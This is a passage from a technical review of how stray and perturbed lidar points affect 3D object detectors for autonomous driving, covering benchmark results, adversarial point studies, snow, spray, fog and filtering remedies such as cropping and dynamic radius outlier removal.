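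Background noise is the only noise type that can isolate the effect of irrelevant points, provided the tester keeps the added points out of the objects' boxes and out of the sensor's line of sight to the objects. It is also the closest to Zhou and Sun's 2018 test of Apollo. Song and colleagues' noise tables for KITTI-C and nuScenes-C have no row for background noise, and neither do Ding and colleagues' Robo3D results.

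Crosstalk is the next best match. Moving 1% of the points in a KITTI frame of 120,000 points creates 1,200 stray points. Objects hold less than 1.5% of a frame's points, so on average fewer than 18 of the moved points come from objects. A pedestrian 40 metres away, with about 23 points, has a 79% chance of keeping them all. For most objects, such a change is irrelevant, provided the moved points don't land on or in front of them.

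### Noise on every point in nuScenes

Qu and colleagues tested their own detector, RSDNet, against three others and against a baseline, which is RSDNet without its noise-removal training. All five are closely related designs that sort the points into voxels. The table gives their mAP at six strengths of Gaussian noise:

| Strength | HEDNet | SAFDNet | FSHNet | Baseline | RSDNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
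| 0.01 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 68.7 |
| 0.05 | 58.5 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 64.0 |
| 0.08 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 51.2 |
| 0.10 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 34.2 |
| 0.125 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 7.5 |

Accuracy falls slowly at first and then sharply. FSHNet loses 8 points between the clean frames and a perturbation strength of 0.05, and another 37 between 0.05 and 0.10. Its average over the six strengths, 33.8, is far from its score at most of them. A benchmark that reports only an average over strengths would not show where the detector fails.

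Qu and colleagues add the noise to the "normalized input" and do not say how these strengths convert to metres. If normalising meant dividing the coordinates by the detector's range of 54 metres, the weakest noise would move points by about half a metre in each direction. Shifts that large, about the width of a pedestrian, would be unlikely to leave the mAP almost unchanged.

Another of their tests is better evidence of the unit's size, which is probably about one metre. They moved whole frames by 0.5 units, and the baseline's mAP fell from 68.0 to 46.9. At 54 metres to the unit, this would have been a shift of 27 metres, and practically no box would have matched its label. A shift of half a metre fits much better, because nuScenes averages its score over four limits on the distance between box centres, from half a metre to four metres, and boxes shifted by half a metre or slightly more would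 mainly fail the strictest limit.

The strengths probably correspond to typical shifts of 1 to 15 centimetres along each axis. Read literally, the formula makes the strength a variance, the square of the typical shift, so the shifts would be 10 to 39 centimetres. The smaller values seem more plausible, because a 10-centimetre shift along each axis should lower the score by more than 0.2 points. Common lidar specifications allow errors of 2 to 10 centimetres, so under either reading the collapse happens at or beyond the edge of a lidar's ordinary inaccuracy.

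A rough calculation helps explain why these detectors tolerate small shifts but not large ones. Take voxels 7.5 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high, the size that Song and colleagues use for nuScenes, and assume that the points lie anywhere in them with equal probability. Gaussian noise then moves the following shares of points into a different voxel:

| Typical shift along each axis | Points that change voxel |
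|---|---|
| 1 cm | 23% |
| 5 cm | 79% |
| 15 cm | 98% |

At 5 centimetres of noise, most points are in the wrong voxel, yet the detectors keep nearly 90% of their accuracy. They evidently don't need each point in its exact voxel as long as the overall shape is preserved. At 15 centimetres, the noise blurs a pedestrian's outline and makes flat ground rough. The table can't separate these two effects.

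### Noise on whole frames and on objects alone

nuScenes-C and KITTI-C include some of the same noise in two versions, one for the whole frame and one for labelled objects only. If the levels have the same strength in both versions, the difference gives a rough estimate of how much the noise outside the objects matters. Song and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their results allow it. The following table gives the loss in points of mAP on nuScenes-C, and of car AP on KITTI-C, averaged over the five levels:

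| Detector | Gaussian, whole frame | Gaussian, objects only | Uniform, whole frame | Uniform, objects only | Impulse, whole frame | Impulse, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, nuScenes-C | 13.5 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| RoboFusion, nuScenes-C | 12.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| RoboDistill, lidar only, nuScenes-C | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| RoboDistill, cars in KITTI-C | 7.0 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

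RoboFusion uses both lidar and cameras, as does RoboDistill, Song's own detector, except in the lidar-only row.

For CenterPoint, noise on the whole frame lowers accuracy about twice as much as noise on the objects. SORBET, which tests shifts of up to two centimetres, found a similar pattern in the number of changed detections. The effect of noise outside the objects therefore appears on two datasets and with two measures.

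The effect may be smaller than the table suggests, because false detections lower mAP but don't affect a count of lost objects. Noise on the whole frame can roughen a hedge or a wall until part of it looks like a pedestrian, and the detector then adds a false box without missing anyone. Separate recall figures would show whether the detector also missed more real objects.

Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. In the lidar-only row, impulse noise lowers the score less when applied to the whole frame than when applied only to the objects, even though the whole frame includes the objects. The two versions may move different shares of an object's points, or differences of half a point in score may be due to chance.

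In the KITTI-C row, by contrast, nearly all of the loss for cars comes from noise on the objects rather than on their surroundings. Perhaps the points on a car are enough to detect it, while the smaller classes in nuScenes depend more on context. But this version of RoboDistill also had clean camera images, and Song and colleagues had prepared its image network on corrupted ones. The row is encouraging for cars, but the KITTI-C results don't cover pedestrians or any other class.

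### Crosstalk in two benchmarks

On nuScenes-C, crosstalk lowers scores only slightly. CenterPoint falls from 59.3 to 56.6, RoboFusion from 69.9 to 68.7, and the lidar-only RoboDistill from 65.1 to 63.1.

The Robo3D version is much harsher. Ding and colleagues tested six existing detectors at its heavy level on nuScenes:

| Detector | Clean mAP | Heavy crosstalk | Heavy snow | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
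| FUTR3D | 67.4 | 56.4 | 61.4 | 60.6 |
| UVTR | 65.4 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| TransFusion | 67.3 | 54.8 | 61.5 | 59.4 |
| AD_BEVFusion | 67.9 | 53.8 | 62.0 | 59.9 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 58.4 | 64.8 | 63.3 |
| MetaBEV | 68.6 | 58.9 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

Crosstalk lowered these detectors' scores by 8.5 to 14.1 points, and for five of the six it was worse than both simulated snow and fog. All six also had undamaged camera images, so a detector that relies on lidar alone might have lost more.

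The benchmarks probably differ mostly in the strength of the noise. The nuScenes-C results are averages over five noise levels, whereas the Robo3D results come from the heaviest of three. Calling a detector "robust to crosstalk" therefore means little without specifying what share of the points the tester moved and how far.

Among the results with random noise, the Robo3D figures are the strongest hint that scattered false points can seriously harm detection. But crosstalk also displaces real points, including a few on objects. Because Ding and colleagues report only averages over classes, the loss could also come mainly from false boxes around the stray points.

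### Cars, pedestrians and types of detector

For results by class, the best source is the July 2026 analysis by Chandorkar and colleagues, who changed the points in the way most harmful to each detector. They compared cars with a group that they call safety critical, made up of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. PointPillars and PillarNeSt sort points into pillars, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use voxels. The table gives the relative loss of AP on nuScenes:

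| Detector | Added, cars | Added, safety critical | Shifted, cars | Shifted, safety critical | Removed, cars | Removed, safety critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 85.4% | 36.5% | 10.0% | 23.9% | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| PillarNeSt | 32.2% | 54.8% | 20.2% | 38.9% | 24.6% | 41.1% |
| CenterPoint | 3.9% | 21.9% | 65.5% | 85.8% | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| FocalFormer3D | 7.8% | 31.8% | 38.9% | 81.5% | 20.6% | 34.8% |

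Performance fell more for the safety-critical group, the people most likely to die in a collision, than for cars in ten of the twelve comparisons. When points were added, CenterPoint lost 3.9% for cars but 21.9% for the safety-critical group, so a test on cars alone would have made it look robust.

Both exceptions involve PointPillars, whose relative loss may look small because its accuracy was low to begin with. Chandorkar and colleagues trained it themselves, and its mAP on clean frames was only 35.9, compared with 58.0 to 70.5 for the others.

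Added points degraded the two pillar-based detectors more than the voxel-based ones, while shifted points degraded the voxel-based ones more. Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the pillar-based detectors' sensitivity to added points to the coarse way pillars divide the scene. A pedestrian fills only a few pillars, so a handful of extra points can change the description of most of them. Voxels also divide the scene by height, so a stray point above a pedestrian's head usually falls into a separate voxel. However, small shifts move more points across a boundary in this finer grid.

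The choice of attacks explains some of this contrast. Chandorkar and colleagues chose at least one attack to suit the weaknesses of each detector, and they expected added points to work well against pillars. The results confirm that expectation but do not support a general ranking.

The perturbations mostly caused detectors to miss objects rather than report false ones, as was also found in Apollo. FocalFormer3D missed a particularly large number of objects when points were shifted, even though it is designed to reduce misses. Chandorkar and colleagues attribute this to its attention mechanism, which lets noise from distant points affect the features of a real object. This would be the relevant effect for stray points, but they did not test it separately by changing only distant points, so it remains a plausible explanation.

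Adding or removing points mostly harmed detection of objects near the car less than detection of distant ones. Shifting points, however, harmed detection about as much for objects within 20 metres as for those 35 to 50 metres away.

### Hi-ALPS and its enlarged boxes

An optimised attack leaves it unclear whether the detector is weak or the attack unusually strong. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, therefore tested six detectors with a ladder of changes that use no knowledge of the network. At each level they changed a quarter or half of the points in every object that the detector had found in KITTI:

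| Level | Change to the object |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Random points move slightly in random directions |
| 2 | Random points move towards the object's centre |
| 3 | The outermost points move towards the centre |
| 4 | Points appear or disappear at random places in the box |
| 5 | Points appear or disappear at the edge of the box |

A sixth level is reserved for optimised attacks, which they did not run. They repeated each test three times, and the results differed by at most 3%.

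Level 1 had little effect on any detector. When half the points changed, mAP fell to about 75% of its clean value at level 2 and below 50% at level 5. At level 4, adding points did more harm than removing them. In one scene, the detector Part-A² missed a car after points were added at random inside the car's box, but found the same car when half of it was missing.

Level 2 differs from level 1 in how far points can move as well as in direction, so the results don't show that detectors resist random noise and fail only when the changes have a direction. At level 1, a point can move by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, which is about 4.5 centimetres for a typical car and 2 centimetres for a pedestrian. At level 2, it can move all the way to the box's centre, which is over 2 metres from the corner of a car's box. The permitted distance is up to 50 times as large, so the drop to 75% may have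 little to do with direction. A fair comparison would move the same points equally far in random directions.

Pedestrians were the most vulnerable class. This finding is based on the share of detected objects that disappear after a change, which is similar to the loss rate of a consistency test. But the measure also counts a pedestrian as lost when the box shifts enough that its IoU with the old one falls below 0.5, so some "lost" pedestrians probably still had a box around them. Chandorkar and colleagues used nuScenes, which does not score by IoU, and still found larger losses for vulnerable road users in most cases. Strict scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the classes.

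Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari found no clear difference in robustness between grid-based, point-based and hybrid detectors. PointRCNN, a point-based detector, and PV-RCNN, a hybrid, tended to keep the most accuracy. PointPillars was the only detector harmed more by adding points at the edge of the box than by removing them, and only when a quarter of the points changed. That result is consistent with the July 2026 analysis, but one detector is little evidence.

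One run comes closer to testing irrelevant points. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari enlarged each box before applying level 3, so that the changes also affected the surroundings. They extended every side by 30% of the diagonal, or about 1.3 metres for a car and 60 centimetres for a pedestrian. They extended the top by half as much, left the bottom at ground level, and moved a quarter of the points.

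mAP was lower for all six detectors than in the run without enlarged boxes. PointPillars, SECOND and VoxSeT missed more objects, and every detector except PointRCNN and Part-A² produced more false positives. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari conclude that the surroundings provide context, such as an object's position in the scene.

The run does not isolate the effect of that context, because Level 3 moves the outermost points towards the centre, and points from the road or a nearby wall can end up inside the object. An irrelevant perturbation, by definition, moves no points into the object. Most of the outermost points in an enlarged box probably belong to the background, so the object may have kept more of its own points than in the original run, yet the detectors did worse. Moving the surrounding points sideways or outwards would show whether the cause was damaged context or clutter inside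 the object.

### Points and objects placed near a car

Some searches for harmful changes do not alter the car itself. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari mention work by Yang and colleagues that adds points above a car to hide it from the detector, and work by Tu and colleagues that puts an object on a car's roof, like luggage, to mislead systems that combine lidar and cameras.

Points above a car can meet the strict definition of an irrelevant perturbation, because the car keeps all its points and nothing blocks the view of it. But such points are only centimetres or decimetres from the car, and in a pillar-based detector they fall into the same pillars as the car's roof. If they make the detector miss the car, the detector has a problem with clutter close to an object. This doesn't show whether it also reacts to a speck of dust beside a building forty metres away.

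### The gap between random and worst-case noise

CenterPoint allows a rough comparison between random and optimised noise, because Song and Chandorkar and their colleagues both tested it on nuScenes. The losses are relative to its clean score:

| Change | Classes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random impulse noise, whole frame | All ten | 2.7% |
| Random Gaussian noise, objects only | All ten | 13.7% |
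| Random Gaussian noise, whole frame | All ten | 22.8% |
| Optimised shifts | Cars | 65.5% |
| Optimised shifts | Safety critical | 85.8% |

The optimised shifts did three to four times as much damage as the worst of these random tests. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different copies of the detector and probably different sizes of shift. An exact figure would require equal limits on how many points change and how far they move.

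Random noise can do more harm than an attack. Chandorkar and colleagues also tested an attack that had no access to the network's internals, and it reduced AP on nuScenes by at most 2.6%. CenterPoint lost more, 4.5%, to the random crosstalk in nuScenes-C. The most harmful changes seem to be rare among all possible ones, and hard to find without detailed knowledge of the detector.

Random tests are the better guide for rain, dust and insects, because the positions of these objects are not chosen to mislead the detector. Worst-case tests still matter because someone could interfere with a lidar on purpose, and because a fleet of cars processes so many frames that it will eventually meet some rare arrangements by chance.

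### Whether any method proves a bound

None of these benchmarks or searches proves an upper limit on the harm that added points can do. A search that finds a damaging arrangement shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a search that finds none does not rule one out.

A proof of robustness would have to show that, for a given frame and pedestrian, no set of up to k added points outside the object can make the detector miss that pedestrian. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz et al., 2021) is one example of work on robustness proofs for networks that read point clouds. To apply to stray points in a full street scene, such a proof would have to cover every step of the detector, including the grid and the removal of surplus boxes.

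A detector's design can rule out some effects of irrelevant points without any testing. If the frame is first cropped to the ROI, points outside it have no effect. In a purely convolutional network, points cannot directly influence an output from beyond its receptive field, which reached about 11 metres in the earlier example of a ten-layer encoder. This second guarantee fails if the detector also uses whole-scene attention or limits the number of occupied cells, and it does not cover the suppression of overlapping boxes.

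Within the receptive field, a tester could try every position for a single point. The example encoder's field of 95 by 95 cells has 9,025 of them. A detector that processes 62 frames a second, the speed reported for PointPillars, would need less than two and a half minutes to test one point in each cell at a single height. The time grows quickly with the number of points:

| Added points | Arrangements | Time for one pedestrian in one frame |
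|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,025 | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | 41 million | 7.6 days |
| 3 | 122 billion | 63 years |

Different heights, intensities and positions within each cell would multiply these numbers. Testing every arrangement of the ten points used in the 2018 test is therefore infeasible.

Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If a tester tries 1,000 random pairs of points and the detector finds the pedestrian every time, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all pairs would make it miss the pedestrian. Out of 41 million pairs, that could still be up to about 120,000.

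## Stray lidar returns in real weather and traffic

Falling snow can put far more stray points close to a car than the 2018 test of Apollo did. Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*, estimated up to 1,500 snow points per frame in a square eight metres wide, centred on the lidar. If the Apollo test's 1,000 points had been spread evenly over a circle with a 120-metre radius, only one or two would have landed in that square. A snowflake can also replace the return from a pedestrian behind it, whereas the Apollo test left every original point in place. If a detector misses someone in snow, the cause may be the extra points, the missing ones or both.

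### How a snowflake takes a pedestrian's point

A lidar measures how much light comes back over time and reports a point where it finds a peak. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, modelled what happens when snowflakes hang in the beam. Each flake reflects part of the pulse, the rest travels on to the object, and several echoes reach the sensor. The strength of each echo is roughly proportional to

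reflectivity × share of the beam intercepted / distance²

If the sensor reports only the strongest echo and that echo comes from a snowflake, the point appears at the snowflake's distance and the object behind it loses a point. If the object's echo is stronger, the object keeps its point, but with a lower intensity.

Hahner and colleagues assume that flakes reflect 90% of the light and that the beam widens by 3 millimetres per metre. The next table uses these values, and assumes a round beam, to give the strength of the echo from a flake 3 millimetres across as a multiple of the echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away.

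| Distance of the flake | Share of the beam | Dark clothing (reflects 10%) | Light clothing (reflects 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 10 m | 1% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 20 m | 0.25% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

In this example, the flake's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, which helps explain why snow returns cluster near the sensor. Very close to the lidar, echoes weaken again because the emitter and receiver sit side by side and their fields of view don't yet overlap. Dark clothing also makes a pedestrian's points easier to replace.

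Echoes from targets within about three metres of each other can merge because the lidar pulse is that long. A snowflake just in front of a pedestrian may therefore distort the pedestrian's echo instead of producing a separate point.

### How many snow points there are, and where

The Canadian dataset (CADC) contains 7,000 labelled frames from winter drives around Waterloo, Ontario. Pitropov and colleagues estimated snowfall by counting the isolated points near the car that a filter removed. They classed snowfall as light at 25 to 249 removed points, medium at 250 to 499, heavy at 500 to 749 and extreme at 750 to 1,500.

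Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, counted snow over the whole forward view. They used CADC and WADS-3D, a set of frames from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where snowfall is heavier:

| Dataset | Snow points per frame | Share of all points | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADC | 142 to 4,447 | 0.66% to 21.4% | 6.7% |
| WADS-3D | 764 to 19,386 | 0.69% to 28.3% | 9.0% |

WADS-3D uses a 64-beam lidar and CADC a 32-beam one, which explains part of the difference in the counts. All these figures are also estimates produced by filters. Kurup and Bos (2021), in *DSOR*, tested a filter that Yang and Bos later used, and found that only 65% of the points it removed were snow. Yang and Bos added an intensity check, which should make their counts more accurate.

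Kurup and Bos had people label individual snowflakes in the original WADS recordings. They report that most snow returns lay within 20 metres of the sensor. Earlier work they cite found that snow returns follow a log-normal distribution over distance, with a peak near the lidar and a long, thin tail.

Snow returns are usually faint. In *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025), a study of how a car can track its own motion by lidar in snow, most snow intensities were between 0 and 2. A cut-off at 1% of the maximum intensity removed most of the flakes, so the scale probably runs to about 255. Kurup and Bos caution that flakes close to the sensor can reflect strongly. Still, the Apollo test gave its points random intensities, so many of them were probably much brighter than a typical snowflake.

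### Detection of cars and pedestrians in snow

Hahner and colleagues trained seven detectors on clear frames from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded in bad weather, and tested them on other real frames. They called snowfall light if the filter would remove 10 to 79 points from a box ten metres long and two metres wide and high in front of the car, and heavy from 80 points. These are the AP values for cars up to 80 metres away:

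| Detector | Clear | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 45.4 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 45.2 | 41.3 | 39.5 |
| CenterPoint | 44.1 | 40.9 | 38.7 |
| Part-A² | 42.8 | 38.0 | 36.6 |
| SECOND | 42.1 | 37.8 | 36.1 |
| PointRCNN | 41.8 | 39.0 | 36.7 |
| PointPillars | 38.2 | 34.1 | 30.9 |

Every detector lost between 5 and 7.5 points from clear weather to heavy snow, and PointPillars lost the most. But the three columns come from different frames, with different traffic and distances, so snow may have caused more or less of the drop than the table suggests.

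Yang and Bos found that such comparisons can mislead. On both of their datasets, AP for cars tended to rise with heavier snowfall. The cars in the snowier frames returned more points, which made them easier to detect. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on the cars caused the extra returns. The snow enlarges the cars and scatters light in all directions, whereas smooth paint reflects much of a slanting pulse away from the sensor. Their measurements of clean and snow-covered cars support this explanation.

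They also compared the same frames with and without the snow points. Because the traffic stays the same, this comes close to a test of irrelevant points in real weather, except that it removes points instead of adding them. Removing the snow raised AP by an average of 6.72% on WADS-3D and hardly changed it on CADC. A filter cannot restore returns that snowflakes have replaced, so the gain must come from removing extra points.

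Heavier snow in WADS-3D may explain the contrast, as Yang and Bos argue, but they also retrained the detectors on CADC to suit its sensor, while using KITTI-trained detectors on WADS-3D without retraining. The gain could also consist largely of fewer false boxes, and some of the snow points were right beside or in front of a car. So the comparison doesn't establish that distant flakes made the detectors miss cars.

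There is much less evidence on pedestrians. Yang and Bos left them out because the snowy scenes in WADS-3D contained too few. Hahner and colleagues show a frame in which PV-RCNN missed a pedestrian surrounded by snow clutter unless it had been trained with their simulated snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports pedestrian scores on CADC of 11 to 21 for detectors trained on clear KITTI frames, and 42 to 50 for detectors trained on CADC. KITTI used a 64-beam lidar and CADC a 32-beam one, so the gap may not be due to snow alone. CADC contains about 63,000 pedestrian labels, which would allow the comparison with and without snow points to be repeated for pedestrians.

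### Spray and whirled-up snow

Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, estimate that roads in northern America and Europe are wet enough for spray on about 100 occasions a year, compared with 13 for blizzards and 12 for dense fog. They fixed water nozzles to the back of a car, had it overtake a test car and cut in, and recorded the spray with two roof-mounted lidars. The cloud of false points behind the overtaking car was 13.5 metres long at 60 kilometres an hour and 22 metres long at 100.

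In another test, the spraying car stood ten metres ahead. One lidar, the HDL-64, has a rotating housing that throws off water, while droplets collected on the fixed housing of the other, the VLP-32C. Walz and colleagues counted the points and scored PV-RCNN's detections at two IoU thresholds:

| Lidar and spray | Points | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDL-64, clear | 4,993 | 100% | 100% |
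| HDL-64, coarse spray | 5,219 | 100% | 77.1% |
| HDL-64, fine spray | 5,480 | 96.2% | 25.0% |
| VLP-32C, clear | 2,015 | 100% | 100% |
| VLP-32C, coarse spray | 1,001 | 90.9% | 77.6% |
| VLP-32C, fine spray | 128 | 17.8% | 15.5% |

The clean lidar recorded about 10% more points in fine spray. The detector still found the car almost every time, but the box was often the wrong size or in the wrong place. The wet lidar lost 94% of its points, and the detector no longer found the car.

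With the clean lidar, false boxes were the main problem during overtaking. The detector found the spraying car at every distance but also reported nonexistent objects in the spray. The rate of these ghost detections reached 100% when the car was 16 to 24 metres ahead, and in the faster trial it was 100% from 20 to 32 metres. A metamorphic test that checks only for lost objects would pass all of these frames, even though a false obstacle can make a car brake unnecessarily.

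*SemanticSpray++* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2024) labels recordings from a wet airstrip, where a test car followed a car or a van at 50 to 130 kilometres an hour. CenterPoint, trained on nuScenes, scored an AP of only 30.7 for the car. After further training on frames from the same test car without spray, its AP on the spray recordings rose to 88.8, so most of the initial shortfall came from differences such as the position of the sensor rather than from the spray. CenterPoint still produced false boxes in the spray after this training. The number of points on the vehicle ahead also fell as speed and spray increased, so these recordings, too, combine extra returns with missing ones.

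The recordings are a subset of the SemanticSpray dataset. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) labels every point of 16,565 scans in this dataset as background, vehicle or spray. Testers could use the positions of the labeled spray points instead of inventing them.

Cars whirl up dry snow in much the same way. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes trials in Finland and Sweden in which a car ahead whirled up snow. The lidar recorded a few noise points nearby and left large areas empty in front and behind, where the snow blocked its view.

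### Fog, rain, dust and exhaust

Fog mostly removes points from a lidar scan. Its droplets scatter the pulse on the way out and back, so distant objects return too little light to register, and some of the scattered light produces false points near the sensor. In a fog chamber, *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) found that lidar reached no farther than 25 metres when visibility was below 50 metres. In such fog, a pedestrian 40 metres away returns no points, so no detector can find them using that lidar alone.

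An object hidden by fog may still appear in the raw signal as a weak peak behind the fog's own echo. The *Fog-FWL* (2026) dataset keeps the full signal of each pulse so that software can look for such peaks. It leaves natural fog to future work. *LiSnowNet* (2022) describes an earlier dataset by Heinzler and colleagues, recorded in a climate chamber with artificial rain and fog, with every point labeled "clear", "rain" or "fog". With these labels, researchers can measure how many false points each condition produces and how far away they lie.

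Rain also leaves a thin film of water on the road, which reflects the pulse forwards, away from the sensor, so parts of the road disappear from the point cloud. Hahner and colleagues identify wet roads as the main cause of lost road points in the Seeing Through Fog recordings. These gaps could matter for detection, because PointPillars sometimes detects objects where there is a distinctive gap in the ground points. The recordings could help test whether this happens on wet roads.

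Dust, exhaust and steam form local clouds. Walz and colleagues cite recordings by Peynot and colleagues in which a cloud of airborne dust produced laser returns and hid the obstacles behind it. Exhaust in cold air and steam from a manhole consist of fine droplets, so they should affect the beam like a small patch of fog. An exhaust plume starts right behind a car, so its points are much closer to a road user than most randomly scattered points.

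### Sunlight, other lidars and reflections

Sunlight can produce false points even when there is nothing in the air. *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (Goyal, Gutierrez-Barragan and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in a sensor that counts single photons. The sensor sorts photons by arrival time into narrow slots and calculates the distance from the fullest slot. Sunlight is equally likely to add a photon to any slot. If an object is dark or far away, a slot filled by sunlight can hold more photons than the slot with the object's echo, and the point then appears at an arbitrary distance along the beam.

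Sensors usually discard weak peaks before they output a point cloud. Goyal and colleagues point out that public datasets therefore contain few false points from these peaks, but also lack some real ones, such as those from a distant pedestrian in dark clothes. When they simulated the unfiltered signal, farthest-point sampling picked many false points, as expected of a method that tends to select isolated points.

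Other lidars can cause a similar error. If a sensor receives a pulse from another car's lidar, it measures the delay from the wrong starting time and places a point at a false distance. Goyal and colleagues list this interference among the causes of ambiguous peaks, but they don't measure how often it happens in traffic.

Glass, polished metal and standing water can act as mirrors. The pulse bounces off the surface, hits an object elsewhere and returns by the same path. The sensor calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so a ghost point appears behind the mirror. *Fog-FWL* cites a 2026 dataset, Ghost-FWL, for finding and removing such points. A test should not normally place points behind a solid surface, but one that imitates reflections has to allow them behind windows and similar surfaces.

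### Dark cars and missing returns

An object can lose nearly all its points even when there are no stray returns. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows a frame from a commercial driving system on a rainy day, with two cars side by side. The white car has a normal number of points, but the black one has almost none because its echoes were too weak for the sensor to register. If a detector missed the black car, the cause would be these missing points rather than irrelevant ones.

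The remedies differ too. Removing stray points from the frame would not help detect the black car, but a more sensitive lidar, a camera or a radar might. In Walz and colleagues' spray trials, radar detected the car ahead throughout.

Weak echoes and stray returns can also contribute to the same miss. A snowflake's echo may be stronger than a black car's but weaker than a white car's, so the black car loses more of its few points. To separate the causes, testers can record how many points each missed object returned. If the detector misses a pedestrian who returned about as many points as in clear weather, extra points are a plausible cause. If the pedestrian returned only three points, the missing returns are enough to explain the miss.

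The vehicles and pedestrians in these studies were missed in recordings and staged trials, which cannot show how often stray returns have contributed to collisions. In Kurup and Bos's clearest example, snow hid two oncoming vehicles, and a simple method that groups neighbouring points into objects missed both. To trace a collision to stray returns, an investigator would need to take the raw lidar frames from the seconds before it and rerun the software without the stray points.

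### When a test may simply add points

Real stray returns lie on the path of a laser pulse, and they usually lie closer to the sensor than points in an even scatter:

| Kind of stray point | Share within 20 m of the sensor | Effect on returns from objects |
|---|---|---|
| Even scatter over a 120-metre circle | 3% | None |
| Sunlight, if every distance up to 120 m is equally likely | 17% | Replaces the true return |
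| Falling snow in WADS | Most | Can replace or weaken them |

How much the replacement matters depends on the density of the snow. A pedestrian 40 metres away returns about 23 points. Suppose that snow replaces the same share of these as it makes up of the whole frame. The lowest, average and highest shares in WADS-3D then give the following losses:

| Snow as a share of all points | Pedestrian's points lost, on average | Chance of losing none |
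|---|---|---|
| 0.69% | 0.2 | 85% |
| 8.97% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 28.34% | 6.5 | Under 0.1% |

The true losses may be smaller, because many snow points come from pulses that would otherwise have gone into the sky, or larger if the pedestrian is wearing dark clothing. Either way, a test that only adds points is reasonable for very light snow, single insects and scattered dust, provided the points lie along the paths of real pulses and have realistic intensities. In dense snow, such a test is too lenient because it keeps points on the pedestrian that a real lidar would have lost.

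An even scatter can also be too harsh, because some of its points fall in the shadows behind solid objects. But it puts too few points near the car. An average WADS-3D frame contains several thousand snow points, mostly close by, which could fill far more of a detector's limited number of pillars than 1,000 scattered points would.

If the software's designers intend points outside the ROI to have no effect, adding points there is still a fair test, because that requirement does not depend on weather. A single repeatable violation shows that the software does not meet the requirement, however unnatural the points are.

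## Experiments on filtering and retraining

After the 2018 test, Baidu suggested retraining Apollo's detector on altered frames. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Han, Shen and colleagues found that retraining a slimmed-down PointRCNN on noisy frames raised its AP for cars in such frames from 61.0 to 64.4. The noise had lowered the original detector's AP by 19.6 points, so retraining recovered about a sixth of the loss. Other remedies delete stray points before the network processes them, attach a confidence to each point, or add other sensors. Deleting points is riskiest for distant pedestrians, because the lidar records few points on them.

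### Cropping to the road area

Cropping each frame to the region of interest before detection would remove almost all the points that Zhou and Sun added. But they only compared frames with and without the added points, and did not test cropping. A fair test would need two copies of the same detector, one trained on full frames and one on cropped frames. Testers would run both with and without added points, and count lost detections near the road edge separately.

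A separate experiment gives a rough idea of how much cropping could reduce accuracy. PointRCNN's AP for hard cars was 7.4 points higher when its second stage could use one metre of surroundings. Cropping removes this context only for objects near the edge of the ROI, so it should have little effect on detecting a car in the middle of a wide road.

The crop can remove points on a pedestrian at the kerb as well as the context around them. If the map or the car's estimate of its own position is off by 25 centimetres, a person half a metre wide can lose half their points. When Pham and colleagues removed 60% of the points on every object, about a fifth of Apollo's detections changed. An outdated map is worse. If roadworks move traffic onto ground that the map records as verge, the crop deletes all the points on anyone there, and the lidar detector cannot recover them.

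### Deleting points with few neighbours

Outlier filters need no map. They rely on the fact that a point on a solid object usually has neighbours on the same surface, while most snowflakes and specks of dust hang alone. The simplest version, radius outlier removal, deletes point p if

N(p, r) < k

where N(p, r) is the number of other points within a distance r of p, and k is a set minimum. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* describes the drawback, which is that a fixed radius also deletes distant objects. The gaps between a lidar's points widen with distance, so a distant object's points have few close neighbours. Charron and colleagues therefore proposed dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR), in which the radius grows with the distance d from the sensor:

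r(d) = max(r_min, β × α × d)

Here α is the angle between neighbouring points on a beam, in radians, β is a multiplier, and r_min keeps the radius from becoming too small near the car.

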